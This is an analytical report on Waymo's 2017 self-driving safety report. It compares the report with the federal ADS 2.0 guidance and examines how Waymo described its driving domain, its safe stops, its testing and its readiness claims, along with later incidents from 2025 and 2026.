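# Waymo's October 2017 safety report, "On the Road to Fully Self-Driving"

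## What the government asked for and what Waymo published

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It began in 2009 as the Google self-driving car project, and by October 2017 its cars had driven themselves 3.5 million miles on public roads in four US states. That month, Waymo published *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, a 43-page account of how it designs and tests its cars for safety. Waymo was the first company to answer a federal request to publish safety self-assessments.

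Waymo was still running trials at the time. Waymo's *Let's talk self-driving cars* (2017) describes residents of greater Phoenix, Arizona, who had been riding to work, the grocery store and soccer practice since April with a test driver on board. The vehicles were Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivans, which Waymo bought from Fiat Chrysler and fitted with its own sensors, computers and driving software.

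The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted a scale for classifying such vehicles from SAE International, a standards organization. At Level 0 the human driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car sometimes helps. A Level 2 system does part of the driving while the human watches the road. At Level 3 the system watches the road too, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, but it works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. An "automated driving system" is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Waymo classified its own system as Level 4. It had tested a Level 3 system on freeways in 2012 and found that drivers trusted it too much to retake control safely.

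The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, regulates motor vehicle safety, while the states license drivers and register cars. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. It issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and the agency can order a recall if a defect turns up. The department's 2016 policy said that no specific federal legal barrier prevented the sale of an automated car that met the existing standards and kept a conventional design. A minivan that still had its steering wheel fit this description. The department chose to issue guidance because new standards take years to write.

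### The guidance of September 2017

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao (2017), in *A Vision for Safety*, launched a new version of that guidance in Michigan on 12 September 2017. The document is the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, or ADS 2.0 for short, and it replaced the 2016 policy. Its core is a set of 12 safety elements:

1. system safety
2. operational design domain (the places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which a company designs the system)
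3. object and event detection and response
4. fallback to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop
5. validation methods
6. human machine interface
7. vehicle cybersecurity
8. crashworthiness
9. post-crash behavior
10. data recording
11. consumer education and training
12. federal, state and local laws

For each element, the department gave goals and some possible approaches, usually in a page or less. It let companies choose their methods because no single standard yet existed for judging those methods.

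Companies could then publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. The department intended it to show the public, particularly states and consumers, that a company was considering the safety aspects of automated driving systems, communicating and collaborating with the department, encouraging the industry to establish its own safety norms, and building public trust through transparent testing and deployment. These four purposes do not include proving that the cars are safe enough for the road.

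The department encouraged companies to state, for each element, either that they had considered it during product development or that it did not apply to the product. It wanted concise information, not an exhaustive account of every step, and it warned companies to leave out confidential business information because the public would read the assessments. Companies did not have to file an assessment, and NHTSA had no mechanism to compel one. The agency encouraged companies to publish before testing or deployment but did not require them to delay either. The assessments were "not subject to Federal approval."

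The 2016 version was more demanding. The department planned for companies to send NHTSA's chief counsel a letter for each automated system, covering 15 areas. For each area, a company official would sign one of three answers: the system meets the guidance, does not meet it, or falls outside it. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before road testing of a new automated feature began, and a new letter after any significant update. The change in the possible answers matters more than the change in length, because ADS 2.0 removed the option to say that a system fell short, and a company can sign "considered" much more easily than "meets".

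The old letter was voluntary under the 2016 text, in which the department only raised the possibility of a later rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017) describes the letter as mandatory, which is an understandable confusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* points out that the department had also urged states to require the letter before they issued permits, and that California's motor vehicle agency proposed to do so. In ADS 2.0 the department told states not to write the guidance into law.

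The department dropped three of the 15 areas: privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that had lobbied for changes of this kind, approved of all three cuts. It argued that privacy belonged to the Federal Trade Commission and registration to the states, and that there was no consensus on the ethics of automated driving. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department's website still said these subjects "remain important and are areas for further discussion and research." The Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take* traced the new federal position on privacy from a footnote to a web page to a series of expandable questions and answers. The department also removed sharing from the "data recording and sharing" element, which became "data recording". Waymo's report, written to the shorter list,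 has no section on privacy or ethics.

### Publication and structure

Waymo published the report on Thursday, 12 October 2017. In its blog post, Waymo said it was releasing the report "today" and had helped launch a public education campaign "earlier this week". Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Putting Up Billboards to Build Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, dates that launch to Monday, 9 October. A Canadian insurance site's repost of the announcement, Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), is dated 5 October, which is a week too early.

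The same Thursday, John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, wrote to Secretary Chao. In his letter, quoted in the Daily Herald's *Waymo the first to deliver detailed self-driving safety report to feds*, he presented the report as an overview of lessons from 3.5 million miles on public roads and billions of miles in simulation. The newspaper described the report as a submission to the department, but according to Snyder and Gardner (2018), in *Cue the Crickets*, Chao had made clear that companies should publish their assessments and not send them to NHTSA.

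Waymo may also have had Congress in mind, though the report doesn't mention it. Pending bills would have made safety assessments compulsory. The House had passed its bill on 6 September, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, on 4 October. The Daily Herald incorrectly reported that both chambers had passed one.

Snyder and Gardner reported that Waymo's assessment was still the only one in early January 2018. By August 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, including Waymo, with a notice that inclusion does not mean federal endorsement or approval. The department had presumed that companies would want to update their assessments. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020) is such an update and still addresses the same 12 elements.

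The 2017 report opens with an introduction with an illustrated primer. Five numbered sections follow: three pages on Waymo's system safety program ("Safety by Design"), seven on how the vehicles work, ten on testing, four on dealings with riders and the public, and a one-page conclusion. The last nine pages contain an appendix of test scenarios, a glossary and endnotes.

This order is Waymo's own and does not follow the government's list. In a message to partner groups, which The Advocacy Monitor's *Publication of Waymo Safety Report on Self-Driving Cars* reproduced, the company presented the report first as an account of its safety work and added that it "also contains information responsive to DOT's guidance." A reader who wants to check the 12 elements has to look for them:

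| Element in ADS 2.0 | Pages | Waymo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | 10–12 | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, backup systems |
| Operational design domain | 16 | Limits on area, roads, speed, weather and time of day |
| Object and event detection and response | 14–15 | Laser, camera and radar sensors; software that predicts what others will do |
| Fallback (minimal risk condition) | 17 | A safe stop; spare computer, steering, brakes and power |
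| Validation methods | 20–29, 35–39 | Simulation, closed course, public roads |
| Human machine interface | 30–32 | Screens, audio cues, a "Pull Over" button, live rider support |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | 18–19 | Barriers between driving controls and wireless links; encrypted messages |
| Crashworthiness | 11, 21 | Fiat Chrysler's certification of the minivan |
| Post-crash behavior | 18 | Automatic alert to an operations center; repair and testing before return to the road |
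| Data recording | 18 | Analysis of video and sensor data after a collision |
| Consumer education and training | 30 | Briefings for each new rider; a public campaign |
| Federal, state and local laws | 16 | Traffic rules built into the system as safety requirements |

Waymo addressed every element in some way. It did not use the two acknowledgments, so readers have to infer from the discussion that the company considered each element, though this is not hard.

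Waymo's answers vary in detail, and the one on cybersecurity is fairly specific. Waymo states that the onboard maps and the computers that determine the car's movements are inaccessible from the wireless connections, and that the car does not need a constant connection to operate safely. An outside expert with access to a vehicle could test both statements. Waymo is vaguer about data recording. The department recommended that cars record whether the system or a human was in control before, during and just after a crash, and that companies be able to share such data with the authorities. Waymo writes that it analyzes "all available data" after a collision, but it does not list what the cars record. It adds in an endnote that it reports crashes consistent with state law.

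Waymo arguably did more on consumer education than it had to. An endnote in ADS 2.0 marks the passage on education as not applicable to testing, and Waymo's cars had test drivers aboard at the time. The company still described how its research team prepares each new rider and pointed to Let's Talk Self-Driving, the campaign it had launched that Monday with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Safety Council and other groups. Korosec called the campaign part education and part promotion.

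### Crashworthiness, worked through

Crashworthiness is a vehicle's ability to protect people in a crash. It is the only element for which the government gave companies an example answer, so it is a good test of how little they needed to write.

In ADS 2.0, the department reasoned that automated cars would share the road with ordinary ones for a long time, and that other drivers would sometimes hit the automated cars. It therefore said that occupant protection should work as intended whether the system or a human is driving. It also encouraged companies to study any unusual seating layout and to consider using the car's sensors to improve protection in a crash.

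NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gives a worked example of this for an imaginary Level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. Under structural integrity, NHTSA suggested summaries of crash simulations, component tests and physical tests, along with their benchmarks. Under occupant protection, it suggested a summary of the best practices and internal standards behind the design. If the vehicle would carry children under 12, the company might describe how it detects them and where car seats and booster seats go. The last heading, on other road users, covers how the design accounts for crash forces from other vehicles and seeks to reduce injuries to pedestrians.

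Waymo answers in five sentences on two pages. On page 11 the company defines crash safety as protecting passengers through the car's structure, seat restraints and airbags, and says that the federal standards cover it and that manufacturers must certify their base vehicles. On page 21 it says that the vehicle is a modified 2017 Pacifica and that Fiat Chrysler certified the minivans it sold to Waymo as compliant with all applicable standards.

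Most of what NHTSA suggested for this element is missing. Waymo summarizes no crash simulations or physical crash tests. It does not mention child seats, although it says early riders were taking their children to soccer practice (the only ages it gives are "teenage"). It does not discuss pedestrian injuries here either, although its glossary defines crash safety to include harm to other road users. Waymo reports thousands of additional tests after it installed its equipment, but the functions it names are brakes, steering, locks, headlights and doors. HackerNoon's *Is Waymo's Driverless Car Safe?* raised the question of what happens in a crash to the computer in the trunk and the sensors on the roof. The certification, as Waymo describes it, applies to the minivans that Fiat Chrysler sold, and the report does not describe how the added equipment behaves in a collision.

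Such a short answer is defensible. NHTSA's hypothetical vehicle had exemptions from the agency, so its maker could not just cite full compliance with the standards. Waymo was using a production minivan from an established manufacturer, and certification carries weight for such a vehicle. Waymo also had a legal reason to keep the minivan compliant, since the department warns in ADS 2.0 that taking a vehicle out of compliance can violate federal law.

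Waymo's five-sentence answer met the guidance. ADS 2.0 has no compliance requirement, and NHTSA offered the template as an illustration of what companies "may want to provide". On this element, the department encouraged only concise information and an acknowledgment that the company had considered it. But the answer's main fact was that Fiat Chrysler had certified the minivan, which federal law already required before the manufacturer could sell it.

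## Where the cars may drive and what happens when they cannot continue

A Level 4 system drives without human help only inside its operational design domain. Waymo could cite Fiat Chrysler's certification of the minivan for crashworthiness, but it had no such certificate for the domain. Waymo pointed out that a domain can be as small as one fixed route on slow streets, in daylight and mild weather. A shuttle on that route and a taxi that covers a whole city could both be Level 4, so the label is not very informative without a description of the domain.

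### The domain Waymo disclosed

In ADS 2.0, the U.S. Department of Transportation listed five kinds of information that the definition of a domain would include at a minimum. Waymo named the main ones as parts of its domain but gave specifics for only a few:

| Minimum content in ADS 2.0 | What Waymo disclosed in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Road types (interstate, local and so on) | City streets, as a development aim; no list |
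| Geographic area (city, mountain, desert and so on) | An approved area that Waymo has mapped in detail; no boundary map |
| Speed range | Part of the domain; no figures |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night; light to moderate rain |
| Other constraints | State and local traffic laws |

The report's only illustration of the domain where the cars may drive is a diagram with labels for terrain, roads and weather. The diagram separates what Waymo had "evaluated, validated and verified" from a "future expansion area", but it gives no quantities, and its caption reads "For illustrative purposes only."

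Elsewhere in the report, Waymo lists the cities where it has tested, but as a record of experience, not as the area where it would let cars drive alone. It writes that the system "must be able to safely drive in snow" before it can cover northern states all year, which implies that snow was still outside the domain. Waymo also says it builds speed limits into the software. A posted limit caps the car's speed on a given street but doesn't determine which streets are too fast for the car.

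The department's guidance allowed this omission. It encouraged companies to define and document the domain but asked only for a concise public assessment, so Waymo may well have had a full definition internally. Still, outsiders can't check Waymo's claim that it designed the system to keep every car within its approved domain without knowing where that domain ends. A boundary map would have been a small addition. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) includes a map of the service area for future riders.

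Waymo enforces its geographic limit before the trip begins, and HackerNoon noted that geography is the easiest limit to enforce. Passengers cannot select a destination outside the approved area, and the software will not create a route that leaves the geofence, a virtual boundary around the streets Waymo has mapped.

To make those maps, Waymo drives test vehicles through an area and uses their sensors to build a three-dimensional model of the roads, curbs and sidewalks. The mapping team adds crosswalks, traffic lights and signs. Staff also study local rules, such as the different requirements in California and Texas for turning right where there is a bike lane. On the road, the car compares its sensor data with the map to work out its position, so it does not have to rely on GPS. It can also detect changes to the road this way. If a collision closes an intersection, the car can find another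 route within the domain and alert the operations center, so that other cars avoid the area.

Waymo cannot enforce weather limits in advance like this, because a storm can arrive during a trip. It therefore designed the cars to detect sudden changes, such as a snowstorm, and to stop safely until conditions improve. This follows ADS 2.0, in which the department said that a vehicle outside its domain should move to a minimal risk condition.

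### Stopping without a driver

In vehicles with less automation, a human driver takes over when the system cannot continue. Waymo abandoned that approach after its 2012 freeway tests, in which the Level 3 system drove in a single lane and drivers did not watch the road carefully enough. Waymo calls this the "handoff problem" and argues that it gets worse as the automation gets better, because the driver has less to do for most of the trip and then has seconds to make sense of a difficult scene.

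Waymo published no numbers from these tests, including how many drivers took part or how often they reacted too late. The finding is still plausible. In ADS 2.0, the U.S. Department of Transportation also warned that a Level 3 driver must stay alert to the driving task without performing it, which limits how quickly the driver can take over.

Without a driver, the car has to detect trouble itself. Waymo gives three examples of events that might end a trip: a problem in the self-driving system, a collision, and a change in conditions that affects safe driving. The cars run thousands of checks on their own systems every second. The response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, and it can mean pulling over or simply stopping. Waymo describes six backups:

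- Computing: a second computer runs all the time and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed.
- Collision avoidance: independent systems scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system misses something in its path.
- Steering: the drive motor system has two independent controllers with separate power supplies, and either one can steer.
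- Braking: a full second braking system takes over if the first fails.
- Power: each critical driving system has an independent power source, which keeps it running through a single power failure.
- Positioning: two inertial measurement systems track the car's motion, check each other and take over from each other after a fault.

The second computer is there to end the trip safely rather than complete it. Steering, brakes and power have to keep working after a failure so that the car can get to the side of the road. Waymo gives no failure rates for these parts and does not say how often a backup has had to take over. The backups help less with hazards outside the car. In a storm, every component may still work, and the result then depends on how well the software recognizes the danger and chooses a place to stop.

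The department preferred that cars stop "outside of an active lane of traffic". Waymo quotes this line in an endnote but does not promise to follow it. Its test scenarios include reaching a minimal risk condition when the car cannot leave the travel lane, so the company expected some stops to block traffic.

In a hypothetical trip, a rider in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo tested its cars, uses the app to request a ride across town. The software accepts the destination because it lies inside the geofence. Light rain starts on the way, and the car continues because light to moderate rain is within its domain. When the rain becomes a downpour, the car detects that conditions exceed its limits. It pulls over if there is a shoulder and a gap in traffic, or stops in its lane if it cannot get out. Screens and audio cues inform the rider, and a support specialist can talk to the rider through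 the car's audio system. The car then waits for the weather to improve.

The report doesn't specify the point at which moderate rain becomes too heavy, who or what decides that the car may set off again, or what happens to a rider if the storm lasts for hours. These gaps had little practical effect in October 2017, when a test driver was on board and could take the wheel.

### Whether Level 4 is really Level 3

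HackerNoon called Waymo's Level 4 claim "profoundly slippery" that month. It argued that weather or police activity can change quickly, and that once conditions no longer fit the domain, "the human is expected to take over," which would put the passenger in "very nearly the same situation as Level 3."

Waymo states that a Level 4 system reaches a safe stop "without any expectation that a human driver take over", which distinguishes it from Level 3. The Chandler trip should end the same way whether the rider is watching the road or asleep. A Level 3 car may also stop by itself, and ADS 2.0 suggests this for cases in which the driver does not respond. But that stop makes up for a driver who failed to take over, which a Level 4 passenger never has to do.

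Later in the same article, HackerNoon made a better objection, accepting that the car would stop without help but doubting that it would stop in a good place. To pull over, the car may have to change lanes and pick a stopping place after conditions have already exceeded what its designers allowed for. HackerNoon thought this would take a lot of planning ahead at best and was "wildly unrealistic" at worst.

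### When the stop is the problem

Stopped cars can cause serious traffic problems, as they did in San Francisco during a power outage on Saturday, 20 December 2025. The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). A resident told Fortune that five of them were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

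Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stalls to a backlog of confirmation requests. Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car may also request a confirmation check before it proceeds, and so many requests came in at once that some cars waited too long for a response. Waymo didn't disclose how many cars stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate.

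This account mentions no hardware fault, and the cars were arguably still inside their domain, since Waymo had designed them to handle dark signals. Waymo's 2017 report said that cars could contact the operations center for more information about road conditions but remained responsible for the driving at all times. A car that waits in an intersection for an answer may fit that description, but it holds up the drivers behind it as a broken-down car would. The report also listed power outages among its test scenarios, as an example of unexpected lighting conditions, but that scenario concerns whether one car can cope in the dark, while in San Francisco many cars needed help at the same time.

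In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes a stronger version of the Level 3 objection than HackerNoon's, because his does not depend on a passenger taking over. In his view, a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. Smith has pushed SAE for four years to define a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. Waymo's 2017 glossary shows why he wants one, because it requires only a "reasonably safe" state and its sole example is a complete stop, with no mention of where.

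Smith also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to fix if the company manages each car independently. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. A stop that is safe for the people in the car can endanger others if it blocks a fire engine. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power failures so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, and it promised to update its emergency procedures.

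Bad weather caused similar trouble the next year. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. One blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo, which said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, paused the service at about 11 a.m.

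Five days later, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service without waiting for the cars to detect anything. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November, and Waymo cited forecasts of a severe atmospheric river and very high tides, as KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* reports. In 2017 Waymo had described a car that would stop when it met a storm. Keeping the cars off the road prevents them from stopping in bad places, but it leaves people without service when the weather is at its worst.

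### The domain in late 2026

The domain has grown a great deal since the trial in greater Phoenix. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The total was 15 by mid-November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

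The weather limits have widened too. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions the system could handle, while the company was still working on snow. Snow is hard to avoid in Denver, where service began on 1 September, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026). But an opening in late summer doesn't show whether the cars will drive through a snowstorm or stay in the depot.

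Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated the software before returning to freeways in late July. A closed lane is the kind of change that Waymo said in 2017 its cars could detect by comparing the map with sensor data.

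Despite the fix, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Paoletto lists the incidents behind the decision: three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, without a collision or injury according to Waymo, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had allowed freeway driving in five operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Meanwhile, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

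## How the report described testing and readiness

Before removing the test driver, Waymo had to satisfy itself that a car could drive well in the conditions it was designed for, because no federal agency would check this first. Its 2017 report explained the company's test methods in some detail but included almost none of the results.

### From hazard analysis to the whole fleet

Waymo's engineers start by working out what could go wrong, and the report names three techniques they use. In a preliminary hazard analysis, they list the dangers early in the design. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could lead to it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they work out what would happen if each part failed. The findings become requirements for hardware, software or procedures, and help determine which driving situations Waymo tests.

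A badly timed left turn is an obvious danger, and Waymo uses one as its main example. At South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left when they find a gap in the oncoming traffic. To do so, they have to move out into a five-lane intersection. A driver who goes too early may cause a crash, and one who waits too long annoys the drivers behind. A software change that affects this turn goes through five steps:

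1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the intersection, with the same dimensions, lanes, curbs and traffic lights. The new software drives through it thousands of times.
2. They vary the scene, which Waymo calls "fuzzing". They change the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and they add pedestrians, motorcycles that ride between lanes, or joggers who zigzag across the street.
3. Waymo loads the software into a few vehicles, and its most experienced drivers test it on a private track.
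4. Cars with the new software go onto public roads, where they must first show that they can travel a predetermined route safely and consistently.
5. Waymo sends the update to the entire fleet. Engineers keep monitoring it and turn difficult encounters on the road into new simulations.

Fuzzing creates thousands of tests from one real turn by varying its details. If engineers try ten speeds for the oncoming car, ten timings for the light and ten starting positions for a pedestrian, they get 1,000 versions of the turn. The software may misjudge the gap in some of them. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If the simulated driver always brakes for a minivan that edges out, the turn will look safer than it is in Mesa. Waymo says it checks its simulations against driving on the track and the road, but it published no measure of how well they agree.

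Waymo says the cars learned to inch forward at the arrow and turn after oncoming traffic had passed. The company calls this a success but doesn't report how many attempts failed or how large a gap the cars need.

In Waymo's simulator, up to 25,000 virtual cars drove up to 8 million miles a day, and the total for 2016 was 2.5 billion miles. At their peak, the virtual cars covered more than twice as many miles in a day as Waymo's real cars had driven in eight years. But simulated miles are not equivalent to real ones. Waymo concentrated on hard situations in simulation and skipped "monotonous highway miles", so engineers may learn more from a simulated mile than from an ordinary one. They may also learn less from it if the virtual cars have already driven through the same intersection many times.

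Waymo uses the track, a 91-acre mock city in California nicknamed Castle, to stage situations that rarely come up in traffic. It has high-speed roads, suburban driveways and a railroad crossing. Waymo had people jump out of canvas bags and portable toilets there, lie on skateboards, and throw stacks of paper in front of the sensors. A car might have to drive hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads to encounter some of these situations. Waymo used the course to develop more than 20,000 scenarios for its simulator.

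Waymo's cars still met unexpected situations on public roads. In Phoenix, they encountered watering trucks moving at 3 mph on 45 mph roads, and in Austin they saw horizontal traffic signals for the first time. By October 2017, the cars had driven 3.5 million miles in more than 20 cities and were adding tens of thousands of miles a week.

Waymo tested the hardware separately. The camera system alone had to get through more than a hundred laboratory tests before it was used on public roads. Engineers also sprayed, shook, froze and heated components for weeks to simulate years of wear, and they drove a car through Death Valley while taking over 200 measurements a second.

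### Driving skills and common crashes

A behavioral competency is a driving skill that a system should show in its operational design domain. Waymo's appendix lists 28 that the U.S. Department of Transportation had recommended and 19 more of Waymo's own. The department's 28, adapted from research at the University of California, Berkeley, include merging, parking, navigating roundabouts, obeying a police officer who overrides a traffic light, and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks.

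Waymo's additions fill some surprising gaps in the recommended list, which covers responding to other cars' lane changes but has no separate entry for making one. The list also covers pedestrians at crosswalks and at the side of the road, but not people elsewhere in the road. Waymo added entries for both situations, along with animals, school buses, railroad crossings, reversing and equipment failures. It calls the 19 additions "examples", so its full list was probably longer.

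Waymo tested each skill on the track and then in simulated variations of the track tests. For left turns across oncoming traffic, it set up dozens of situations, some with a large truck blocking the car's view or a very short green light, and then created hundreds of simulated variations of each. Waymo does not say what counts as passing. The standard matters because a car that handled 99 roundabouts out of 100 would arguably have the skill but still be unfit to drive without a human.

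Waymo also tests whether the car can avoid common crashes or make them less severe. It drew these tests from NHTSA's 37 pre-crash scenarios, the agency's database of fatal crashes, and its own experience. Four types of crash get the most attention:

| Crash type | Share of vehicles in crashes | Example of a Waymo test |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 29% | A slower car ahead brakes hard |
| Turning or crossing at an intersection | 24% | Another driver runs a red light |
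| Running off the road | 19% | The road is wet and its lane markings have faded |
| Changing lanes | 12% | Another car drifts out of its lane |

These shares add up to 84%. In the main text, Waymo describes this as the share of all crashes, but the appendix gives the figures as shares of the vehicles involved. The two measures can differ a lot because a rear-end crash involves at least two vehicles, while a car that runs off the road may be the only one involved. If half of all crashes were two-car rear-end crashes and half were single cars leaving the road, the rear-end crashes would account for two thirds of the vehicles.

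The slip barely affects Waymo's choice of tests, since all four crash types are common. A bigger limitation is that the figures describe how human drivers crash. Software can fail in ways that people don't, and Waymo has to find those failures through hazard analysis and its own testing.

### The readiness claim

The report explains in a few sentences on page 12 how Waymo judged readiness. It says the combined knowledge from Waymo's tests, national crash data and studies of everyday driving "plays a major role in our understanding of our system's readiness." Waymo says it uses this understanding to evaluate safety before it lets cars drive without a human, and that it verifies that risks have fallen to the levels identified in its analyses. It apparently had internal thresholds.

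The report gives no pass mark, pass rates, crash count, disengagement rate or comparison with human drivers. ADS 2.0 did not require any of these. But Waymo offered the volume of its testing as a reason for confidence, and volume means little without results, because a company could simulate 8 million miles a day whether its software failed often or hardly ever.

Some test results were already public because California required companies to report disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because the system failed or the test driver took over for safety. Waymo (2016) reported 124 of them in 635,868 miles between December 2015 and November 2016, or about one every 5,100 miles. It attributed 51 to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted maneuvers by the car, 20 to perception problems, 10 to reckless road users and 6 to wrong predictions of what others would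 do. Construction zones, emergency vehicles, debris and weather accounted for the other seven.

The overall disengagement rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles in a year. Disengagements in which the car detected a fault in its own technology, such as a broken wire, fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07, while those in which the driver had to take over for safety fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. The driver takeovers matter more for a car with nobody at the wheel, because a human stepped in when the car had not handed over control.

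Disengagement rates are a flawed measure of safety. Waymo left out many thousands of routine switches to manual driving, as the state's definition allowed. It also said its objective was to gather data, not to minimize disengagements. A company can lower its rate by staying on easy streets, and most of these miles were on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Waymo had a better measure available because it replayed disengagements in its simulator to predict what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. The 2017 report doesn't include a count of the collisions these replays predicted.

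### What 3.5 million miles can show

Waymo's road mileage was far too small to show that its cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone. The company cites 37,461 US road deaths in 2016, and Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, which gives roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over Waymo's mileage is:

3.5 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.04

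A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 96% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a chance of about 66%, so no one could tell the two apart from a record with no deaths.

To find out how many miles would be enough, suppose that a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To show at 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, *n* has to be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

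*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000000012) ≈ 250 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Waymo had driven 1.4% of it.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers, based on the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

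Crash counts become informative after far fewer miles than death counts, because crashes are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about seven over Waymo's 3.5 million. A fleet would need to drive only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was no higher than the human rate. Google's cars could not meet that standard because they had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though seven were too minor for a state report. An updated count would still have let readers compare Waymo's crash rate with the human rate. Researchers at Virginia Tech had already made such a comparison for the Google fleet and found that it might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but that it had not driven enough miles for conclusions about injuries or deaths.

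All of these comparisons are weaker because test drivers supervised the miles and could take over before a mistake became a crash. The record therefore reflects the car and the driver together. The software also kept changing. Waymo had driven 2.3 million miles by the end of November 2016, so about a third of the total came from the following year's versions. The national death rate covers all kinds of roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is only a rough benchmark for minivans on city streets.

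Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and recommended supplementing road miles with simulation, scenario tests and hardware tests. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods, and suggested pilot studies before widespread use. Waymo's choice of methods was sound, since it used much the same mix, but outsiders could not judge how well the cars had done.

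### The 94% figure

Waymo says in the report's introduction that 94% of crashes involve human error, and it argues that its technology could save thousands of lives. The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007, and NHTSA weighted them to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The investigators normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%.

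NHTSA warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver with worn tires takes a badly signed bend slightly too fast on a wet road and slides off, an investigator might assign the critical reason to the driver, although a better sign or new tires could have prevented the crash. Investigators also inspected the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they may have missed internal faults.

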